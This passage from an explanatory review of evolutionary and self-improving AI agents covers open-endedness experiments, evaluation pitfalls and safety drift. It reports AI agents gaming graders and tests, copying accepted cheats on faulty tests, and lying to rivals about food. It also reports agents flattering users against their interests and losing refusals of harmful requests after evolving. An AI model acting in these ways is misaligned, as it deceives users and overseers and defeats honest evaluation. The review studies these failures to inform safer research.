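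5. The system must therefore keep producing and testing ideas, and learn from the results.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. If "a wide range of tasks" includes making endless discoveries, the conclusion follows almost by definition. Otherwise, a system could outperform people at every existing job and still discover nothing new.

In the third step, Hughes and colleagues hold language models to a stricter standard than AlphaGo. They judge AlphaGo by whether it surprises human players, and accept that an observer who knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. They judge language models by an observer who can model the training data, which no human can do. They concede that such models may seem open-ended to people because human memory is limited. By the standard they use for AlphaGo, that would count in favour of calling the models open-ended.

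The argument is about superhuman AI, so the success of ordinary language models does not refute it. But their success does show that broad ability does not require an open-ended process. Language models can handle many tasks their developers never specified because their training text covers so many subjects. Training on such text has prepared systems for unspecified tasks far better than evolving a collection of skills has.

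In 2024, Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from scaling up training on passively collected data would soon level off. Post-training has since become more important, which fits their view that such data would not be enough. However, a model that practises on mathematics problems with checkable answers still works on tasks that developers have chosen or approved. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are a better example of what Hughes and colleagues had in mind, because the system combines a language model with an outside test. But people still choose each problem and write the evaluator.

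### Can a model replace human curiosity?

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures together, from 2008 until about 2016. Each picture came from a small neural network that turned positions on the screen into colours. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, the site mutated the networks behind them, and others could continue evolving the published results. Nobody set a goal, yet visitors found faces, insects and cars.

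Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. In each session, a model started from a published picture or a random set, chose parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every setting six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better in this table:

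| Who chose the pictures | Resemblance to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model with standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the model produced more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more variety. It often published dozens of near-copies of the same image. When it was given ten earlier steps of its session, several runs filled up with pictures of soda cans seen from above. People also moved between less similar subjects. One lineage of images evolved by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while one evolved by a model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

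Giving the model a different personality description in each session almost closed the gap in scores. But noisy patterns made up 10 to 20 per cent of the resulting collections, and they may have scored highly for variety because they confused the captioning model. Earle and colleagues themselves found the human collection more evocative and diverse.

This result is a warning for systems like OMNI that rely on a model's sense of what is interesting. The experiment did not test such systems directly, since *OMNI-EPIC* explicitly compares each new task with similar old ones, and most of the Picbreeder agents had no instruction to seek novelty. The experiment also predates Gemini 4, but a newer model would not necessarily do better, because Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

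### Can evolution continue without a goal?

Nobody wrote a fitness function for natural evolution. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested whether artificial evolution could also work without one. The simulated organisms must meet physical constraints, including an energy requirement that rises with genome length. One term of this requirement is 0.005 × length^1.5, which comes to 5 units for a genome of length 100 and 40 for one of length 400. The program adjusts the constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and brings back archived genomes when variety falls too low.

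In 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, evolution stayed active, meaning that enough genetic changes lasted for more than 500 generations. But the organisms' complexity levelled off in all seven. Sharma then let organisms alter their surroundings by releasing a chemical, and compared them with organisms that used up the same energy without releasing anything. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the two groups had equally simple behaviour. No experiment met the study's criterion for open-ended growth, which was steadily rising complexity.

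The claim to have removed fitness needs qualifying, because a person still chose the criteria for survival. The program selects survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, their success in gathering resources and the stability of their interactions, without combining these into one score.

*TerraLingua* (2026) starts with far more capable organisms. Each is a language-model agent on a grid, where it must find food, can reproduce, and lives for at most 100 steps. Agents can also leave written notes that others may read, edit or destroy. The model's weights never change, so only the notes can carry knowledge across many generations. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

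| Version | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |

Agents prompted to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected to eat and reproduce. In the standard version, notes built on one another. In one run, records of first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. One agent left a note falsely warning others that food was scarce in the south so that it could have the area to itself.

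This is better evidence of accumulation than Genesis provides, but it does not show that the accumulated notes were useful. Populations lasted longest when the agents could not read the notes, perhaps because they had less to process. Language models are also already trained on text about protocols and master plans, so writing one does not necessarily mean that the population invented it. Another language model graded the notes for novelty, and its judgments may be as limited as those of the Picbreeder agents.

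### Transfer to unrelated tasks

No evolved system discussed here has been clearly shown to transfer skills from one kind of task to an unrelated kind. POET moved agents between different obstacle courses, and AdA coped with unfamiliar tasks inside one simulated world. Momennejad and Raileanu likewise conclude that open-ended systems typically handle variation within one environment or family of games, without transferring abilities to fundamentally different ones.

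They attribute this to how such systems reuse skills. An agent can repeat a whole skill in a similar situation, but does not break it down into smaller operations, such as comparing, retrieving and checking, that it could recombine for a different problem. They propose training models to predict which basic operation should come next, and illustrate this research proposal with examples from physics, evolution and neuroscience.

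The hyperagents described earlier came closest to such transfer. Their meta agents, which had evolved on other tasks, produced better graders for Olympiad mathematics. But the meta agents transferred a method of improving agents, while a pretrained language model supplied the mathematical knowledge. They also had a score for the new task, which a system facing an unspecified task would not have.

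## How can one tell whether an evolved system has really improved?

Evolution keeps whatever scores best, but a candidate can score well without being better. It may have been lucky. It may have adapted to the tasks in the test and be no better at others (*overfitting*). Or it may have found a way to earn points without doing what the designers wanted. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### The luckiest candidate

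Suppose a search produces a hundred variants of an agent, and none is better than the original. Each has a 50 per cent chance of passing any given task, and the program tests each one on 60 tasks. On average a variant passes 30, but chance spreads the scores out. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that spread, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The best of a hundred such scores lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, and 50 + 2.5 × 6.5 is about 66. The search will therefore report a rise from 50 to about 66 per cent although nothing has improved. With 16 tasks instead of 60, the best variant would score about 80 per cent.

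A held-out test corrects this. If the winner attempts 60 new tasks, its earlier luck does not carry over, and its expected score is 50 per cent again. That score has a standard error of 6.5 points, which falls to about 2 points with 600 new tasks. The new tasks must play no part in choosing the winner. If the program tried all hundred variants on them and picked the best, it would be selecting for luck again.

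*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection scores overstate accuracy when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the program showed the model four of its failures, had it write four new versions of the instructions, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. Every round used the same selection questions, and 600 other questions were held out for testing. With 16 selection questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements.

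The same problem appeared in GEPA, an evolutionary method for improving prompts. When GEPA started from a prompt that was already good and used 16 questions for selection, its own scores showed a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The progress shown in a search's own log can therefore be mostly luck. GEPA's published results come from separate tests, so this problem does not undermine them.

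Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average and took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as a typical gain. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but these did not reliably improve the final result.

Agents add another kind of luck, because the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* describes searches for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches chose scaffolds by their scores on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 per cent for every search method. The accuracy of a hand-written scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes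 the most common answer, dropped by only about 5 per cent, and it scored higher than the winners on the 2025 questions. Those questions were probably harder, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because the winning scaffolds also scored lower on the 2024 questions than they had during the search when the researchers ran them ten times.

### Fitting the test

An overfitted candidate really is better at the selection tasks, so repeating them will not reveal the overfitting. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of unexpected results from evolution experiments, includes an example. Researchers were evolving small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but had accidentally presented food and poison in strict alternation. The best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating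 and refusing.

A held-out test with new objects in the same alternating order would not have revealed the problem, so the researchers had to make the order random. Held-out tasks therefore need to differ from the selection tasks in the same ways that real use will, though perhaps nobody will know in advance what those ways are.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent did worse on the full set of Polyglot exercises than on the subset used in the search. Luck or overfitting could explain the difference, and rerunning the agent on that subset would help to distinguish them. If it did just as well again, lucky attempts would be an unlikely explanation, though the subset might still happen to suit the agent.

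*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between using benchmark tasks to create changes, to choose among them and to report the final performance. The risk of overfitting is greatest when the same tasks are used for all three. Iacob and colleagues used separate tasks for each in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, they used 10 tasks to suggest changes, 49 to choose among agents and the remaining 166 for the final test. Even this separation weakens if researchers adjust the system after seeing the final results and test it again on the same tasks.

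### Scoring without doing the task

In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases in which a search maximises the fitness function without achieving the intended goal. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each mess it clears up could score more by making new messes to clear up.

Lehman and colleagues describe several physical examples, including one from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground in ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and scored well by falling over instead of walking, some with an added somersault. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

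Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump, and first scored them by the height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This time some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold without any jumping.

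In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to bring landing aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which made the landing count as perfectly gentle.

A held-out test with the same scoring rule would not have caught any of these problems, because a tall creature can also score well by falling over in a new simulation. The researchers found the problems by watching the creatures or by asking why a hard task had suddenly become easy. Correcting the rule worked, but as Krcah found, a corrected rule can have another loophole. It helps to keep a second measure that the search never uses, such as how far a creature travels in a minute.

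Modern agents also exploit the way they are evaluated. Zhang and colleagues reported that one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine satisfied a check without solving the underlying problem. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents could see a simulator's success criteria. Their gains vanished when the criteria changed slightly. In another experiment the survey cites, agents succeeded 15 times out of 36 in the later rounds with access to the grader, and only 5 times without it. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because agents can also learn legitimately from a grader's feedback.

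### What a sound evaluation needs

A convincing claim of improvement needs most of the following, and a claim about general-purpose AI needs all of them:

- *Held-out tasks.* These remove the bias from picking a lucky candidate and can reveal overfitting. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.
- *Several independent runs.* The search itself depends on chance, so one good agent does not show that the method will produce another. Testing the same agent repeatedly cannot answer that question. Researchers have to repeat the whole search.
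- *Baselines with equal computation.* A system may do better only because it spent more. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 study in which evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat a method that simply used more computation on each task, when both had the same budget.
- *Tests of old abilities.* A rising score on new tasks can hide losses elsewhere, as it sometimes did when evolution strategies fine-tuned language models.
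- *Tests on unrelated tasks.* An agent that gets better at fixing Python programs may be no better at anything else.
- *A direct test of the improver.* The swap test described earlier shows whether the new version is better at making improvements.

Baselines should also get the same information as the evolutionary system, including any expert hints in the prompt. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures the effect of the hints. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

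Success at a task does not show that an agent has learned anything useful from it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* explains that an agent can repair a program correctly and still learn a bad lesson, such as a rule that it will apply too widely, and that it can get a useful diagnosis from a failed attempt.

Reward hacking can survive all six, so someone also has to examine what the system actually did.

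### What three studies left out

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is too large to be luck. With 200 tasks the standard error is about 3.5 points, so picking the luckiest of 80 equally good agents would add only 8 or 9 points. But the evolved agent makes several attempts at a task, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts. The study did not give the starting agent the same number of attempts, which would have shown how much. It also did not give the reduced versions equal budgets, test the system on tasks outside programming or run a swap test.

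*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* compared methods using the same budget, prompts and family of language models, which makes it fairer than most comparisons. Its main omission is that it did not repeat the ShinkaEvolve runs on most of the mathematical problems, because running all three methods once cost more than $70 per problem. A different random start might have changed some of the results.

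Iacob and colleagues used held-out tasks and tracked computation, but each of their main comparisons rests on one run per system. On Polyglot, the agent from the search with an evolving evaluator solved 71.7 per cent of the 166 held-out tasks, and the agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 69.9 per cent. This three-task difference could easily be luck. The saving in computation was larger, since the fixed-evaluator search used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens.

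The search with an evolving evaluator used 222 million tokens to find its best paper writer, while the fixed-evaluator search used 43 million. The evolving search had also found a writer after 45 million tokens whose acceptance rate was 38.8 per cent, close to the best writer's 40.5, so most of the advantage remains when both searches use about the same number of tokens. For mathematical proofs, the advantage appeared only in a longer search. The evolving search's prover at 38 million tokens scored 3.73 out of 7, the same as the fixed-evaluator search's prover at 21 million, and only a prover found after 88 million did better. Both kinds of search had the same total budget, so the comparison was fair.

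One smaller experiment meets more of the requirements. Iacob and colleagues used a search to evolve agents that write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the agents on teaching the robot to walk, and the held-out task was teaching it to jump. In one version, the walking task became harder during the search, and in the other it stayed the same. Each version was run five times, with roughly equal numbers of tokens. All five searches with the changing task produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five with the fixed task. Five runs are few, but they at least show how much the results vary.

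These omissions are common. Hu and Tang cite an audit by L. Arce (2026) of 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to the audit's title, most of the papers fail two or more "evaluation traps".

### When the evaluator changes

An evaluator that evolves can keep a test hard as agents improve, but it also removes the fixed standard for comparing scores over time. If an agent's acceptance rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the agent may have become worse or the evaluator may have become stricter, and the score alone does not show which.

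For this reason, Iacob and colleagues could not use the search's internal scores to pick the best paper writer overall. Instead, they took the best writer from each period and compared them afterwards using a fixed panel of outside judges. They chose new evaluators using known judgments, such as decisions to accept or reject human-written papers, but these show only whether the evaluator is improving, not the writer.

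An evaluator can match those judgments and still misjudge new kinds of work. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected for this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the known decisions 80 per cent of the time. But equal acceptance rates are correct only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human-written ones, and no human had reviewed the AI-written papers.

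Language models also score the work of agents that learn from experience after release. Many such agents store each attempt with a score and reuse the attempts that scored well. When the correct answers aren't known, a language model may have to provide the score. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues found that wrong attempts then received inflated scores, so the agents favored their own mistakes when choosing which attempts to reuse. An agent's scores could therefore rise while its work got worse.

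Fixed tests have faults too. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* describes an automated audit of 74 tasks from the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, chosen because agents often failed them. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and also found agent faults in 35. That selection means the audit does not show how common such problems are across the benchmark. But an agent that learns from these failures may be adapting to errors in the test.

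### Benchmarks for agents that learn

Ordinary benchmarks reset the agent before each task, so they cannot show whether it learns from one task to the next. *EdgeBench* (2026) makes the same point about even the more realistic recent benchmarks, which mostly grade finished work. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, list adaptivity, generalisation, efficiency and safety among the things to measure. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure some of these.

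*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) arranges 32 tasks into sequences and records both whether an agent succeeds and how many tokens it uses. It compares two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and GenericAgent, which had success rates between 85 and 96.7 per cent. On one task, OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent. When the same task came up repeatedly, GenericAgent's token use fell by about 68 per cent, while OpenClaw's barely changed. Jiang and colleagues treat falling token use as the main sign of genuine evolution. That seems too strong, because an agent could save tokens by remembering the solution to a repeated task without learning anything useful for other tasks.

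*GDPevo* (2026) contains 240 business tasks, divided into 24 groups, from fields such as finance, health care and law. An automatic process generated them in two days and can produce more as the existing ones become public. Using new tasks protects against the possibility that an agent's language model has already seen the test in training, but scores on different sets of tasks will be comparable only if the sets are equally hard.

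The most detailed of these benchmarks is EvoPathBench, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. Agents trade in simulated markets based partly on real price data. The language model stays fixed, but an agent can revise its stored notes or skills after each of five learning episodes. The benchmark then tests a frozen copy of the agent on unseen episodes. Some agents practise in one kind of market throughout, to test whether their learning carries over to new cases. Others switch to different markets after two episodes, to test whether they forget. A third group learns a rule that stops being true after three episodes.

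The table compares four methods with an agent that does not learn. In the last column, a negative number means less forgetting than in that agent.

| Method | Similar new markets | Markets with altered conditions | Average extra forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 | −0.207 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.822 | +0.293 | −0.476 |
| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 | +0.528 |
| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 | −0.219 |

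SkillOpt and SkillGrad improved performance in familiar conditions and reduced it in altered ones, as one would expect from overfitting. Performance on the first market declined in 20.8 per cent of cases for SkillOpt and 23.6 per cent for the agent that does not learn, but SkillOpt's average loss in those cases was almost twice as large. No method reliably learned to replace a rule that had stopped being true. SkillBoost did best overall, but its developers also created the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing.

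Lin and colleagues also found that when agents proposed four candidate changes at each step instead of one, they produced better candidates but often failed to pick them, and performance under altered conditions fell by 1.463. Requiring each change to pass extra checks cut the share of harmful changes from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent. However, the agents then missed a better candidate 16.5 per cent of the time, up from zero. The checks made the agents more cautious but no better at recognising which changes would help on unseen tasks.

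## Does a system stay safe while it evolves?

Developers normally train a language model to refuse harmful requests, to admit what it does not know and to ask before doing something irreversible. If an evolutionary search scores only task performance, habits that don't affect the score can disappear by chance, and selection works against those that lower it.

### Drift and selection

Suppose an agent starts out refusing to help people break into computers, and evolves on a benchmark of 100 programming tasks unrelated to break-ins. Losing the habit of refusing would not change its score. If each mutation has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the habit and almost no chance of repairing it, the habit has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 successive mutations. Biologists call this kind of change *drift*.

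Suppose three of the tasks involve passwords or network scans, and the agent refuses them although they are harmless. Agents with this habit score 60 and agents without it score 63. If the program picks each parent by comparing two random agents, an agent with the habit is picked only when both have it. A population in which 90 per cent have the habit therefore falls to 81 per cent in the next generation (0.9 × 0.9), then to 66, 43, 19, 3 and 0.1 per cent. Noisy scores would slow this down, since luck can hide a difference of three points. But the agents that are picked also no longer refuse real break-in requests, which the benchmark never tests.

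Adding a safety test to the score helps only as far as the test measures real safety. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that hold "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how good it looks in an alignment test and another for how much good it really does. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. If the two numbers have correlation ρ, the share of randomly drawn beliefs that are deceptive is

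1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

In the simulation, each belief is a pair of numbers, one for how good it looks in a test and one for how much good it actually does. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. When the correlation between the two numbers, ρ, is 0, 25 per cent of beliefs are deceptive, and when ρ is 0.8, about 10 per cent are. Models that did well in the test left more copies. After selection, the deceptive share was about 35 per cent with no correlation and zero with perfect correlation. In a version with three clusters of beliefs, only 10 per cent came from a deceptive cluster, yet the final deceptive share was 32 per cent. Part of that rise may come from the way of counting, because a belief from the neutral cluster can also look good and do slight harm. Since the beliefs are only pairs of numbers, the simulation shows that selection can favour deceptive beliefs but doesn't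 measure how often this happens in real models.

### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word *misevolution* for when an agent's self-evolution goes in an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. In most experiments, they compared how an agent responded to harmful requests before and after it evolved.

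Absolute Zero updates a model's weights by having the model invent coding tasks and learn by solving them. All the models tested after this training had become less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two 200-step runs with a test every 10 steps. Another agent, which operates a computer and trains on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its earlier caution about phishing websites.

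In the memory experiment, the model's weights stayed fixed. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, spent three rounds fixing software and writing down strategies for later use. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining cases, about a quarter of the total, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

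Stored experience can also teach an agent to please people instead of helping them. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, recording past actions and the ratings they earned. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, agents with such histories acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases, while agents without them never did. The researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, so the figure does not show how common the problem is. But in a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, the agent built up its own history. It behaved well until around round 60, shortly after an unreasonable refund earned it a high rating.

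In the tool tests, agents first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the tool they wrote for it. They were then given a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. Across eight language models, 65.5 per cent of the second jobs ended unsafely. There are no results for agents without a saved tool, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from reuse. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3 per cent of the time, but this test measures how well an agent spots malicious code, not how evolution changes the agent.

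The workflow experiment is the closest to evolutionary selection. A program called AFlow generated variants of a workflow for 20 rounds, using their scores on coding tasks to guide the search, and the researchers kept the best performer. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow wrote three answers and chose among them, which improved its score on ordinary tasks. But it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

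Even AFlow uses a tree search instead of a breeding population, and the other systems change through self-training, stored experience or new tools. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents can become less safe as they adapt, but only indirect evidence about evolutionary computation.

### What the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They told agents to treat memories as references and make an independent decision, and they told the workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer. The table shows how far this brought back the original behaviour:

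| Measure | Before | After evolution | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Same agent: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with case histories: unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Evolved workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Same workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In each row, the remedy recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the loss. A short round of safety training raised a self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. A warning to check outside code for danger worked much better, raising the most cautious model's refusals from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues proposed an automatic scan and a second check before reuse, but tested neither.

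Most of these remedies only changed the prompt, so the results don't show that the damage is permanent. Deleting the coding agent's memory would presumably restore its original refusals, because its weights never changed, but it would also delete what the agent had learned.

### Evolution strategies and merged models

No published study seems to have measured refusal or honesty before and after fine-tuning with evolution strategies. The experiments on forgetting, including those by Abdi and colleagues and Ba and colleagues, tested skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Research on the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors has also focused on task performance.

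A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests could drift under ES because most of the change in its weights is random. Nobody knows whether the random changes are large enough in the relevant directions to affect refusal.

Model merging has received more attention. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods can pass on a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. An example shows why an evolutionary search might choose an unsafe blend. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when some internal quantity is above 1, and that this quantity is 2 in a safe parent and 0 in an unsafe one. A blend with 60 per cent of the safe parent has a value of 1.2 and refuses, while one with 40 per cent has a value of 0.8 and complies. If the unsafe parent is better at mathematics and the search scores only mathematics, the search may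 well choose the second blend.

Merging can make a model less safe even when neither parent is malicious. Base models have had no safety training, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending two instruction-trained models with their base models in different proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public, but a blend could be less safe if it combined the base model's tendency to comply with the trained model's skill at following instructions.

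A merged model may be safe if all its parents are. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that no plain harmful request succeeded against ten pairwise mergers of task-specific Llama 2 models. Llama 2 is an old model, and nobody had selected these mergers for performance, so the result does not show that safety would survive a long evolutionary search. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that safety can vary with a merged model's capabilities, so a good average score may hide weaknesses.

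### Learning from harmless work

Researchers have since tested Shao's findings on more models. The models that Absolute Zero trains usually start without much safety training, so they have less safe behaviour to lose. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) instead started with three small models that refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training on reasoning tasks, the models refused about 70 to 75 per cent. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. Despite the word "evolution" in the title, both training methods use gradients rather than breeding a population.

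Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents based on seven language models memories of harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated home, and then tested them with harmful requests. In all 21 comparisons, the agents carried out more of these requests than before, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On one set of web tasks, for example, the share carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

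Zhao and colleagues trace this mainly to what the memories contain. An agent learns from successful experience how to get things done, but seldom when to stop. A memory of lighting a stove is harmless in itself but may help the agent carry out a request to start a fire. The longer prompt was not the cause, since in a related experiment the rate for GPT-4o was 51 per cent with stored experience but 38 per cent with ordinary instructions of the same length. Retrieving more memories at once made the problem worse.

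Some of the change came from greater competence rather than a loss of caution. In the simulated home, 18 to 39 per cent of the newly unsafe cases arose mainly because the agent had learned the right output format from the memories. In those cases, only a formatting mistake had previously stopped it from doing harm. Any method that makes an agent more capable will remove the apparent safety that comes from incompetence.

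Storing examples of refusals helped, but agents then also refused harmless requests. Selection works against refusal because of this same drawback.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tested personal assistants that handle a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. Each assistant first did ordinary tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools. The updates then stopped, and the assistant took safety tests alongside a copy that had never updated itself. The evolved assistants completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the copies. But they behaved unsafely in 43.9 per cent of the tests, while the copies did so in none.

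That contrast is exaggerated, because a program had searched for tests that the copy would pass and the evolved assistant would fail. The full record of the search is fairer:

| Result of the paired attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the evolved assistant was unsafe | 514 |
| Only the unchanged copy was unsafe | 242 |
| Both were unsafe | 591 |
| Neither was unsafe | 2,088 |

The evolved assistants were unsafe in 32 per cent of attempts and the copies in 24 per cent. Updating made an assistant unsafe about twice as often as it made one safe. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the program kept rewriting tasks to provoke failures.

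Changes to tools were the most dangerous. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Every later task that used the tool could then leak information, even if the assistant reasoned carefully about everything else.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) distinguishes this copying of violations within a group from the drift of a single agent that keeps being rewarded for breaking a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

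The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. They could report the fault, or break the rules by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent did. Agents in teams also cheated without an example to follow. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round.

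Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. When a cheat had been accepted, a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent.

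However, the agents copied the cheat rather than inheriting it. Their weights never changed, and the cheat spread through text that they could read. Later in the same conversation, the rate of cheating on a new problem was 70 per cent among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

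The two processes could still reinforce each other in an evolutionary system. AlphaEvolve puts successful earlier programs and their scores into the prompt for the next one, which makes the prompt similar to the shared record in Vaid's experiments. If a program cheats and the evaluator accepts it, selection keeps the program as a parent, and the language model may also imitate it when writing unrelated candidates. This risk is plausible, but Vaid did not test such a system.

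The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, which is good evidence that seeing a cheat succeed need not corrupt an agent, at least on this kind of task.

### When safety survives

Besides Claude's result, another study suggests that safety can last. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this occurred consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance.

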